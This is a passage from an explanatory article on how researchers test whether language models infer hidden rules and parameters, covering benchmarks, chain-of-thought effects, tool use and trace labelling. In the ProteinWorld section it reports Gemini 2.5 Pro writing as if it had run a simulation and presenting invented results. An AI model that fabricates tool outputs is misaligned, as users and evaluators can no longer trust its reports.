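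All seven models lacked the same information, so the missing information alone doesn't explain why the larger ones did worse. Overconfidence might explain it, since the larger models also overshot on the coin. If they put most of their probability on one rating, they would be far from an ideal that spreads its probability over several. In that case, LLaMA 3B's distance may be low more because its predictions were vague than because they were good. The models' average predicted ratings generally got closer to the ideal as evidence accumulated, or at least no further away, which also suggests that the distances make the predictions look worse than they were.

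#### Telling the model its own conclusion

Samanta and colleagues also stated the type to which the model had assigned the highest probability, then asked for the rating. This improved some models' predictions, but only modestly and unevenly. Weighting the predictions for all four types by the model's own probabilities changed the final error by at most about 0.05 stars.

If a model improves when the prompt names the model's own best guess of the type, it had useful information that it wasn't fully using. A clean test of computation has to name the true type instead, because the guess may be wrong. Samanta and colleagues asked the question once for each of the four types, so the answers they collected could also be scored this way.

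In their similar medical triage task, a simulated patient describes symptoms accurately, exaggerates them, plays them down or insists on a self-diagnosis. The model has to judge urgency, which depends only on the illness. The strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80 by the middle of the conversation, but errors in judging urgency stayed roughly flat throughout. Stating the inferred style helped several medium and large models.

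Some of the errors did not depend on the patient's style. Even when patients reported accurately, the models got between 54% and 95% of the urgent cases wrong, often by calling them emergencies. No exact probabilities exist for this task, so Samanta and colleagues compared the answers with the labels in a medical dataset. All seven models date from 2024, and it is an open question whether current frontier models have the same gap.

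### Supplying the rule

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, compare inferring a rule with being given it. They take simple sums from a set of school mathematics problems and alter the arithmetic in one of nine ways. For example, + might mean ×, or the answer might have to be in base 8. The model sees either up to 512 worked examples and no rule, or a statement of the rule and no examples:

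| Model | 512 examples, no rule | Rule, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.3% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 | 87.7% | 83.7% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 72B could follow many rules that they could not infer. GPT-5 did slightly better without the rule, so a model's score with the rule supplied is not necessarily an upper limit on its score without it. GPT-5 may have done better because a short verbal rule is ambiguous about details that 512 examples make clear.

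The averages hide large differences between rules. When Qwen2.5 72B had 512 examples, also giving it the rule raised its accuracy on sums with reversed digits from 24.9% to 85.3%, so its main difficulty was recovering the rule. Accuracy on sums in another base rose only from 36.0% to 43.6%, so there it had trouble with the computation even when it had the rule. Evaluators should therefore report both scores for each family of rules, as well as overall.

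One rule rotates the digits of each number, and 65% of its questions have the same answer as in ordinary arithmetic. Qwen2.5 72B did no better on this rule's questions when given more examples, and did worse when told the rule. O'Brien and colleagues infer that the model had been getting questions right by giving the ordinary answer. Across all nine rules, about a fifth of the answers match ordinary arithmetic. Without those questions, Qwen2.5 72B's score with 512 examples falls from 51.3% to 44.1%, while its score when given only the rule stays at 81.7%.

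A model can also fail to infer a rule because familiar knowledge interferes. When + and the other symbols swapped meanings, Qwen2.5 72B was right 44.5% of the time after 512 examples. When letters replaced the symbols, as in "5 A 4", it was right 99.6% of the time.

#### Marking a rule the designer did not intend

A few examples often fit several rules, so O'Brien and colleagues checked whether a wrong answer came from a reasonable alternative rule. Another language model turned each explanation into a short program, and they gave credit if the program reproduced all the examples and the tested model's answer. This raised GPT-5's score by 59 percentage points with one example, but made almost no difference with 16 or more.

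O'Brien and colleagues used the same programs to locate the errors in answers that were still wrong. After 512 examples, 99.2% of GPT-5's wrong answers followed from its stated rule, but that rule was never correct. This strongly suggests that the errors came from recovery. The 99.2% figure may be too high, because many explanations gave no clear rule, and the researchers accepted a translation of these if it produced the model's answer.

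### Right predictions from wrong laws

Scoring recovery is harder when the model has to state a whole law. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, built a benchmark called Synthetic Universes, which pairs each familiar world with an altered version. In one pair, gravity weakens with the square of the distance in the familiar world and with distance to the power of 2.3 in the altered one. Other pairs alter the laws for springs, pendulums and drag. The prompts use neutral variable names and present both worlds the same way.

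Chauhan tested an agent, a version of Claude Code that could run Python programs to analyse the data. It received a table of observations and had to report a law. To score prediction, a program applies the law to a later part of the same trajectory and to a new trajectory with different starting conditions. The error on each is

NRMSE = √(average squared error) / s

where s is a scale fixed in advance for each family, so that errors in different units are comparable. To pass, the law must have an error of no more than 0.10 on both trajectories. To score recovery, the program compares the stated law with the true one over a fixed range of inputs, with a maximum functional distance of 0.05 where that measure applies. It also checks the form of the law, such as its exponent.

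Twenty answers were clear enough for the program to score:

| | Right law | Wrong law |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions passed | 4 | 6 |
| Predictions failed | 3 | 7 |

Two of the four complete successes were in familiar worlds, so only two of the 18 scored answers in altered worlds passed both tests.

All five laws for the altered drag world passed the prediction test, but only one was correct. In that world, drag grows with speed to the power of 1.6. In one run, the agent fitted an exponent of about 1.54 to the data but reported the familiar linear law, with an exponent of 1, because it was simpler. That law's prediction errors were 0.023 and 0.084, both within the limit. We could not tell from the agent's predictions or final law that it had nearly recovered the true exponent. A pendulum run also passed with a wrong law and even smaller errors, because its test trajectories did not distinguish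 that law from the correct one.

Gravity produced the opposite result. In four of the five runs in the altered world, the agent found an exponent near 2.3, but only one run passed on prediction. In one of these runs, the agent noticed that the point of closest approach moved from one orbit to the next, which rules out an inverse-square law. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the fitted constants built up over several orbits. Refitting the constants while keeping the form of the law would test this. If the predictions then passed, the agent had found the right form but fitted its constants imprecisely.

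#### Whether the data could identify the law

Chauhan planned an identifiability check that fits both the familiar family and a more flexible one to each set of observations. The flexible family includes the familiar law as a special case, so it always fits at least as well. The check therefore uses the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each fitted parameter:

BIC = N × ln E + k × ln N

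N is the number of observations, E is the average squared error divided by the square of the scale, and k is the number of fitted parameters. The family with the lower value is preferred. With 100 observations, an extra parameter adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the value, so it has to reduce E by at least 4.5% to be worth including. The best flexible law must then pass the same two prediction tests as the agent's law.

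Chauhan had not finished these checks when he reported the results. The agent found the altered law in none of its five spring runs, but it is unclear whether the observations were sufficient to find it. Only 22 of the 60 planned trials had been graded, including two answers that the program could not read, and only two of the 22 were familiar-world controls. There is too little data to say how often a familiar law misleads the agent, or whether the agent would have done better in the matching familiar worlds. One family also had a design fault that let agents repeatedly find a conserved quantity the designer had not intended. The results still show that a law can pass either test and fail the other.

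### Acting on an inferred rule

Sometimes the target is an action instead of an answer. *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a benchmark by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), is a text adventure in which a hidden rule determines how to defeat each guardian. In one task, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon needed and the guardian's role determines its colour. The model reads accounts of earlier adventures, then faces a new combination of class and role. It has to go to the right place, buy a weapon, travel to the guardian and fight. The rule determines which item to buy in four of the eight tasks, and extra steps or their order in the other four.

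Zheng and colleagues score recovery by asking the model to describe the rule, which a language model then marks as wrong, partly right or right. They score action by multiplying the success rate by an efficiency score:

efficiency = (n/t − 1)/(n − 1)

Here n is the number of attempts needed to try every possibility, and t is the number the model used. With five possible weapons, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the second 0.375, and on the fifth 0, so a model that succeeds only after trying everything gets no credit.

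Models that described the rules better also tended to act better, with a correlation of 0.54 across six models and eight tasks. The correlation was 0.85 for the seven people who took part. But some models did well without describing the rule. In a task where one role overrides the usual rule, Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 0.60 for action and zero for its descriptions. People scored 0.78 for action and 1.00 for their descriptions.

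Copying explains some of these successes. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of relevant accounts in the prompt and calculated how often a model would succeed by picking at random from the items in those accounts. In one task, the models' scores rose and fell with this chance rate instead of improving as the rule became easier to identify. In several others, scores rose until there were enough accounts to identify the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the models were inferring it.

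To measure how acting affected scores, Zheng and colleagues had two models only name the right item or sequence of steps. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.10 higher on the item tasks and 0.27 higher on the tasks with hidden steps than when it had to act. A model can therefore fail in the adventure after it has found the right answer. Qwen3.5-27B also scored 0.20 higher on the item tasks when it only had to name the answer, but 0.11 lower on the tasks with hidden steps. That may be because the adventure gives partial credit for later attempts, while a model answering directly gets only one attempt. The models could write at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response, which left little room for reasoning.

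### What asking for the parameter changes

Asking for the parameter may prompt a strategy that the model would not otherwise use. A model that normally adapts the nearest observation might fit an exponent when asked for one, then use it to compute the target. The evaluator would see recovery followed by computation, but only because of the question. Samanta and colleagues similarly call stating the inferred type "an intervention on the prediction process".

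Asking a model to state the rule can also make its answers less accurate. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave GPT-4 groups of coloured shapes, some labelled with a made-up word such as "wudsy", and had it label new ones. The rule might be "blue or small", or it might depend on the other shapes in the group, as in "the same colour as a triangle". When GPT-4 had to explain the rule before labelling, its accuracy on the last quarter of the shapes fell from 98.7% to 93.4% for rules of the first kind and from 73.7% to 68.7% for rules of the second. Each condition had only one run per list, so chance may explain some of the drop, but GPT-4o had a larger drop in *MIRAGE* when it had to write the rule first.

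For the simpler rules, 96.3% of GPT-4's labels agreed with the rule it had just stated, but only 44.1% of its final rules were equivalent to the true one. Many of the others were close approximations. Loo and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that the labels and the rule come from a shared internal representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so it could also have used the written rule to choose the labels. The agreement doesn't show which rule, if any, GPT-4 uses when nobody asks it to state one.

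Research on a different kind of self-report suggests using a neutral question as a control. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured signals for states such as happiness and interest inside eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights. They compared the signals just after a request to rate the state with those at the same point in a conversation that continued without the request. The request shifted the signals by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's last response, which had nothing to do with its state, shifted them by the same amount. The ratings were much more closely related to the signals after the request than to those before it. These were not inference tasks, and the size of the effect may differ in those. But the result for the neutral question shows that a change in the signals after a question need not come from what the question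 asks about.

#### Using question order as a control

A designer can measure the effect by giving the same items in separate conversations under four conditions:

- **Target only:** the model's usual performance.
- **Parameter, then target:** performance after the model has stated a parameter.
- **Neutral question, then target:** for example, the model first says how many observations there are.
- **Target, then parameter:** a check on the stated parameter.

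The effect of asking for the parameter is the difference in target accuracy between the first two conditions. If the neutral question produces the same difference, the extra exchange probably caused it, not the parameter. When the target comes first, the later parameter question can't affect the target answer unless the prompt mentions that question in advance. But the model might choose a parameter to fit the answer it has already given. For instance, after answering 1.56 at x = 8, it could work backwards to an exponent of 2. Comparing this parameter with the one from a conversation with only the parameter question would help detect this.

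Suppose a model gets 140 of 200 targets right when asked only for the target and 164 when asked for the parameter first. Whether this gain could be due to chance depends on how many items changed in each direction. If 34 went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. McNemar's test, which Chauhan planned to use for his paired worlds, calculates this probability. Because a model's answers can vary between attempts, repeating the target-only condition shows how many items change when the question stays the same.

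Such an improvement means the model can use the parameter but often doesn't unless prompted. The target-only score is the relevant one for a user who will only ask for targets. A drop suggests that the model's usual method works better than the rule it can state. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the model may already have been using the parameter, or it may have stated one and then ignored it.

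Apart from the questions themselves, the wording has to be the same in every condition. Asking which of four types a user belongs to reveals that there are four types, so the target-only prompt must mention them too. Earlier answers can also affect later ones. In the recommender task, the model guessed the type after each rating, and those guesses were still in the conversation when it predicted the new film. Even when it predicted without a stated type, it had therefore already been asked for the type repeatedly.

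## What longer reasoning, tools and training change

A tester also has to decide what the model may do before it answers. On the power-law item, a model answering directly must produce 0.84 at once, whereas a model using a chain of thought can write out the logarithms first. A model with a code interpreter can use a software library to do the fitting, and a developer can train a model on similar items beforehand. A score from one of these conditions may not reliably predict scores from the others. Researchers disagree about whether written reasoning helps a model find a hidden rule.

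### Where direct answering did better

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared direct answering with chain of thought in 16 models on nine datasets. Each item gives the model inputs and outputs that follow one rule, and the model must produce the output for a new input. The rules transform symbol grids, number lists or phrases.

The models averaged about 30% with direct answers and 25% with a chain of thought, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. The gap was 9.9 points on RAVEN, a text version of the pattern puzzles in IQ tests, but under 3 points on two other datasets. More elaborate prompts did worse, and one that had the model imagine three experts discussing the problem scored 9.6 points lower than direct answering. On the two datasets where the number of examples could vary, the gap widened as the examples increased from 3 to 15.

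One possible cause is the distance a chain of thought puts between the examples and the answer, typically 150 to 500 tokens. A model may make less use of examples that are further back. Zheng and colleagues tested this on six models. First, they had the models produce irrelevant text before answering, by reciting up to eight Shakespeare sonnets or counting down from as high as 400. Accuracy generally fell as this text got longer. Second, they took the reasoning a model had written, without its conclusion, placed that reasoning before the examples, and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy was much higher than with an ordinary chain of thought, but still lower than with direct answering alone.

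Distance is only part of the explanation. On two datasets, the models did better after irrelevant text than after reasoning about the problem, even when the irrelevant text was longer. The content of the reasoning must also have hurt performance, probably because it included wrong rules.

#### Right answers without the right rule

The MiniSCAN dataset consists of phrases in an invented language. Some words have a direct translation, and others are instructions such as "repeat the previous part three times". The model sees 14 examples and then translates a new phrase. In separate prompts, Zheng and colleagues asked the six models to work out the rules, and to apply the correct rules when given them. The models succeeded at both tasks on 5.32% of items, but answered 16.65% correctly with a chain of thought. At least two-thirds of those correct answers were therefore on items where the model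 had failed at least one of the two separate tasks.

Some of those answers may have been right because certain mistakes didn't affect the result. In one example, the new phrase repeats a single noun, "throds", so the answer is its translation, "gloiark", repeated several times. One of the instruction words means "swap the two parts", but swapping identical words changes nothing. Qwen2.5 72B mistook that word for a noun and still gave the right answer. Its stated rules would have put the wrong noun, "flauw", in the middle, so the model must not have followed them. A designer can make such items stricter by using different nouns instead of repeating one.

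On a second dataset, of functions that transform lists, the share of items on which both steps succeeded was close to the chain-of-thought score. Among correct chain-of-thought answers, the model had the wrong rule but a correct direct answer 7.5 times as often as it had the correct rule but a wrong direct answer. On MiniSCAN, the ratio was 3.6. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an answer given after written reasoning still depends partly on the process behind direct answers.

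### Games with hidden rules

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked models to read records of chess, poker, dice or blackjack games and state the rules instead of applying them. Some rules were ordinary and others invented. In one chess game, a piece moves any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Each piece moved at least three times in the record. GPT-4o judged three times whether a stated rule matched the true one, and the majority verdict counted.

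Most models described over 90% of the ordinary rules correctly. On one of the invented chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the corresponding reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, scored below 25%. The reasoning models also scored lower in the other games.

Jin and colleagues then read the failed traces of three reasoning models. The most common error, in 40% to 61% of failures, was doing arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as the suits of cards. Other failures came from generalising too quickly or inventing a rule that the record did not support.

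They explain the failures with a simple model of how errors change from step to step:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise

Here α measures how relevant the model's current sub-question is, from −1 to 1, and γ is how far the model moves its belief in response. If α is 1 and γ is 0.5, each step halves the error, apart from the noise. If α is −0.5 and γ is still 0.5, the sub-question is misleading and each step makes the error 25% larger. Jin and colleagues infer that every problem has an ideal length of reasoning, beyond which errors grow, but this follows only if later steps are worse than earlier ones. If all steps are equally good, the expected error in this formula either keeps falling or keeps rising.

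Better guidance removed much of the reasoning models' deficit. Jin and colleagues gave them a template for breaking down the problem, worked examples without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The models' accuracy on three of the invented rules in chess and dice rose by 20% to 40%, and in most games they overtook the models without reasoning.

The comparison is weakened by its use of different models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, while two of the four reasoning models, including the tested version of DeepSeek-R1, had 32 billion. Size doesn't explain the low score of o3, a leading model at the time. The scoring may also have penalised some correct answers. The invented chess move always ends one row or column to the side, any distance along, so that description would be correct if no pieces are in the way. To mark it correct, GPT-4o would have to work out that it is equivalent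 to the original description.

### Belief updates with reasoning switched on

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a large benefit from reasoning. They tested two versions of Gemma 4 and one of Qwen 3.6, all open models, with reasoning switched on and off. Comparing each model with itself removes differences in size and most differences in training.

In the main task, ProteinWorld, the model has to identify an invented protein from laboratory measurements. The prompt gives the prior and the full probability distribution of every property of every protein. In a small example with four equally likely proteins, one measurement reads −1.47. That reading has a probability density of 0.354 if the protein is "Xylocorein" and 0.012 if it is "Nebulase", and it practically rules out the other two. The probability of Xylocorein is therefore 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967.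 Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643. With reasoning, it calculated both densities step by step and gave 0.967.

The full task had eight proteins, each with eight properties, and the model chose up to six experiments. Filbry and colleagues ran it 40 times, making each protein the answer once in each of five invented worlds. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the models' probabilities were close to ideal after any number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the ideal agent did. The remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or reasoning traces cut off by the token limit. The models also often rechecked a correct answer unnecessarily for thousands of tokens.

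The second task was Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. No exact probabilities exist for the answers, so Filbry and colleagues asked the model how likely each answer was for each animal, then checked whether its beliefs followed from those estimates. Reasoning also helped all three models on this task, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The check measures whether a model updates consistently, which it could do even if it was wrong about the animals.

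#### What code added

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the properties depend on one another in such a way that no formula gives the probabilities. The practical solution is to simulate many random proteins of each type and count how often they would produce the observed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived at this method without a hint. When it couldn't run code, it wrote as if it had run a simulation and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from average values and wrongly ruled out two of the four proteins. With a Python interpreter, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein.

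The table shows how far the model's answers to one small example were from the ideal probabilities. The total variation distance (TVD) is the measure from the previous section. Filbry and colleagues instead used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p(i) × ln(p(i)/q(i)), where p(i) is now the ideal probability and q(i) is the model's. They raised any model probability below one in a million to that threshold.

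| Gemini 2.5 Pro's method | TVD | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Invented simulation | 0.59 | 1.07 |
| Reasoning from averages | 0.42 | 4.89 |
| Real simulation | 0.02 | close to 0 |

KL and TVD rank the methods without code in opposite orders. KL heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something that may still be true. This is a serious mistake in a series of experiments, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. For a single prediction, TVD may be a fairer measure.

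### Why the results disagree

ProteinWorld gives the model every possible protein and the probability of every result, so the model has to apply Bayes' theorem and do the arithmetic. Written reasoning suits this task because each step is a short calculation from known numbers. In MiniSCAN and the card games, by contrast, the model has to come up with the rule itself, and a wrong first idea can make the later steps wrong too.

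The measured effect of reasoning also depends on what is scored. In the small ProteinWorld example, Gemma 4 31B ranked the right protein first with or without reasoning. Scoring only its top choice, as *The Curse of CoT* scored only the final answer, would have shown no difference. Filbry and colleagues say that without reasoning, the newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

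But tasks and measures can't explain everything, because some models do find unknown rules better with long reasoning. In *NewtonBench*, GPT-5 was far better at discovering altered laws than GPT-4.1, which has no extended reasoning phase. The main experiments in *The Curse of CoT* used models that had little or no training in long reasoning, and simply told them to write some. Zheng and colleagues also tested three reasoning models on three of the datasets. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, came from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, which allows a closer comparison:

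| | MiniARC (grids) | COGS (sentences) | RAVEN (patterns) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 27.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain of thought | 15.4% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, long reasoning | 28.9% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |

Asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason halved its score compared with answering directly. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, matched V3's direct-answer score on average but used about twelve times as many tokens. The other two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and o1-mini, did worse than R1.

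Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement, and differences in task probably explain most of the rest. Older models often produce bad hypotheses when prompted to reason. Models trained to reason are better at proposing and checking hypotheses, and their advantage is largest when the remaining work is calculation. A direct test would be to run 2026 models on MiniSCAN and the hidden-rule games with reasoning on and off.

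Reasoning should help current models on the power-law item, because the prompt gives the form of the rule and the rest is arithmetic. If a model does better when it answers directly, the tester should suspect that the target is too close to an observation.

### What is left to test when a model writes code

If the model has a code interpreter and the prompt says that y is a constant times a power of x, the power-law item takes a few lines of code. The model enters three pairs of numbers, calls a fitting function and evaluates the fit at x = 8. The library recovers the constant and the exponent and computes the answer. A correct 0.84 then shows that the model can turn a description into a program, which is useful but isn't the skill the item was meant to test.

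The model has to do more of the work itself when the data are noisy. Suppose the readings at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 100, 21.32 and 7.99, where the second is 5% too high. A common default is to choose the curve with the smallest squared errors in y, which gives the large readings most of the weight. The resulting exponent is 2.25, and the predicted value at x = 8 is 0.93, which is 11% too high. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms is better when errors are a percentage of the reading. It gives an exponent of 2.29 and a value of 0.86, an error of 3%. With a tolerance of 10%, the item would distinguish a model that accounted for the noise from one that accepted the default.

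Designers can leave more decisions to the model by not telling it the family of functions, provided there are enough observations to identify that family. The model then has to choose candidate families, compare their fits and detect when none fits adequately. It also chooses which law to report, and it can disregard a good fit, as Chauhan's agent did when it reported the familiar linear law for drag.

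Testers can also rerun a model's code on new data. Given observations from a curve with an exponent of 2.7, a program that fits the exponent will return 2.7. A program with the exponent fixed at 2 will still apply the inverse-square law, and one that passes a quadratic through the points will give badly wrong values far from those points. The rerun is stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than a mention of an exponent in its trace, as long as that answer matches the program's output.

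### Training on an ideal reasoner's answers

Bayesian teaching, a method from Qiu and colleagues (2026), trains a language model to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant. Tsvilodub and colleagues studied two flight recommenders, one trained this way and the other trained on users' true choices. The one trained with Bayesian teaching agreed with the ideal assistant more often. Both started as the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which agreed with the assistant at close to the chance rate of 33% before either kind of training.

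Models learn less from true answers than from the ideal assistant's guesses, even though the guesses are sometimes wrong. Suppose a user's earlier choices make it 60% likely that they will take the cheapest flight and 40% likely that they will take the shortest. The ideal assistant recommends the cheapest every time. Training on true choices rewards the shortest flight in 40% of such cases, because those users had preferences that their earlier choices did not reveal. With unlimited data, a model could learn these probabilities, which are the posterior predictive, from the true choices, but with limited data a consistent answer is probably easier to learn from.

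Tsvilodub and colleagues re-analysed these models to try to locate the difference. They used linear probes to read each model's beliefs about the user. After five rounds, the beliefs of the model trained with Bayesian teaching were closer to the ideal assistant's (KL divergence of 0.35) than those of the model trained on true choices (0.45). The researchers then calculated what an ideal decision-maker would recommend given each model's beliefs. The model with Bayesian teaching did about as well as its beliefs allowed, but the other model did worse, so training on true choices had left weaknesses in both recovery and computation.

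Transplanting the first model's beliefs into the second supports this. The second model then agreed with the ideal assistant more often, but still less often than the first, as expected if it was also worse at using beliefs.

The models' mistakes differed as well. When the model with Bayesian teaching was wrong, it gave the assistant's second and last choices average probabilities of 52% and 17%. The other model gave them 48% and 26%. Changing the order of the earlier rounds or replacing one of the user's choices with a random one made no significant difference to either model. Replacing three choices with random ones lowered both models' agreement with the assistant.

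These results show that a 9-billion-weight model can learn to infer flight preferences from flight examples, but not how well it would recover an exponent. If a model has trained on a certain kind of item, the tester needs new parameter values to rule out memorisation, and a new family of rules to find out whether the model learned inference in general or only a procedure for the family it trained on. The tester also needs to compare it with the model from before this training, because the trained model's score includes whatever ability it started with.

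### Current models in games without instructions

Scores on hidden-rule tests have risen quickly in 2026. The clearest record comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small games by the ARC Prize Foundation. A player receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of possible actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number people need, and a model gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than people do.

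Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March 2026 and that GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) gives standard-setup scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize lists higher scores for these two models, 100% and 97.72% respectively. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a special setup, and that a system that can run offline won the benchmark's competition with 72.56%.

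The setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. On the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative preserves its earlier reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Earlier reasoning preserved |
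|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard setup, more reasoning usually helped, although a little reasoning was worse than none. When earlier work was preserved, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. The low standard scores therefore came more from lost information than from an inability to work out the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem because the official setup discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI objected that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps the comparison fair.

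Writing code can help as much as memory. Zeng and colleagues built a system that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, the system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. Some of that increase came from replaying games that scored below 80, this time with a higher reasoning setting, and keeping the better result.

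ARC-AGI-3 tests more than recovery. A model can also fail because it explores badly, misjudges the goal or plans poorly, and the score doesn't distinguish these failures. But ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person, which suggests that finding the rules is the harder part. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it wrote separate programs for the maze, the combat and the moving guards in one game, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its tests had no code interpreter.

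### Setting up the comparison

The test conditions should depend on what the tester wants to learn. A tester who wants to know how well an assistant will work for its users should give it the reasoning and tools it will have in use, but should remove the code interpreter to find out whether the model can recover an exponent itself. Direct answering measures what the model can do without written steps, but a failure may only mean that the arithmetic was too long to do at once.

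The best way to measure the effect of reasoning is to test one model on identical items with reasoning on and off. Some reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, do not support direct answering, and a different model is a poor substitute unless the two share a base model. The token limit should be high enough for the model to finish, and the tester should count unfinished answers separately because they are little evidence about either step. If items take several turns, the model must also have access to the same information in every condition.

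A model's answers may also be inconsistent across separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring at least 95% on a review site. A model that considers this more likely than a score of at least 90% contradicts itself. When each question had its own conversation, almost every model broke each of the three consistency rules they tested in over half the scenarios. When the questions shared a conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

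If a model gives an exponent of 2.3 in one conversation and a target that implies 2.0 in another, it may have made two different estimates. Asking for the exponent in several fresh conversations shows how much the estimates vary. If they are all close to 2.3, random variation is unlikely to explain the mismatch, and the model probably reached the target in another way or miscalculated it.

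## Identifying a model's strategy from its chain of thought

A trace often contains evidence that the answer alone lacks. If a model answers 1.12 at x = 8 in the power-law item, its trace may include the step where it squared 3/8, which is a direct sign of the inverse-square law. But testers who read a few hundred traces without a plan can find support for almost any theory of how the model works, so they should set the rules for reading them in advance. The resulting labels describe what the model wrote, which may differ from the process that produced the answer, and careful labelling can't detect that difference.

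### A labelling procedure

The tester first lists the strategies that the item allows and defines the textual evidence for each. For the power-law item, the list could be:

- **Full recovery:** the trace derives an exponent, or an equivalent such as the factor of 0.2031 per doubling, from at least two observations and uses it to compute the target.
- **Recalled law:** the final calculation uses an exponent that the trace did not derive from the observations.
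- **Neighbour-based answering:** the trace starts from one observed value of y and adjusts it without a rule that fits the others.
- **No derivation:** the answer appears without a calculation that leads to it.
- **Other:** for example, a quadratic curve through the three points, or a mixture of methods.

These definitions depend on the final calculation because models often try an idea and drop it. A model might test the inverse-square law, find that it predicts 11.1 at x = 3 instead of 7.99, and then derive an exponent of 2.3. A reader searching the trace for "inverse-square" would label this a recalled law, although rejecting the familiar law on evidence is a good sign of recovery. A model can also report the familiar law against its own evidence, as Chauhan's agent did when it reported the linear law for drag after fitting a different exponent.

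The tester tries the definitions on a few dozen traces and rewrites any that are hard to apply. Two people then independently label a new batch that includes none of those traces. They should not know which model wrote a trace or whether its answer was marked correct, since a reader who knows that an answer is wrong will look harder for a shortcut. The batch should include several traces per item, because a model may derive the exponent on one attempt and assume it on the next.

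The percentage of traces on which the readers agree can be misleading when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reader assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Suppose each reader labels 80 of 100 traces as full recovery and 20 as something else, and they agree on 84. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5, only half of the possible improvement over chance. The readers can settle their disagreements by discussion, but the tester should report the agreement from before the discussion.

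A language model can label the remaining traces once people have checked its labels on a sample. They should check its accuracy on each label separately. If recalled laws are rare, a classifier that correctly labels nearly all the recovery traces but only half of the recalled laws will have high overall agreement with the human labels, yet be of little use for counting recalled laws.

### Four specimen traces

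The traces in this table are invented examples, not output from a model. Each answers the question about y at x = 8, where the correct value is 0.84.

| Strategy | Invented trace | Number that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | "At x = 1, y is 100, so A = 100. Then b = ln(100/20.31)/ln 2 = 2.30. This gives 7.99 at x = 3, as observed. At x = 8, y = 100 × 8^(−2.30) = 0.84." | 2.30, which comes from the data and returns in the last step |
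| Recalled law | "y drops quickly as x grows, so this looks like an inverse-square law. Starting from x = 3, y = 7.99 × (3/8)² = 1.12." | The exponent 2, which no step derives |
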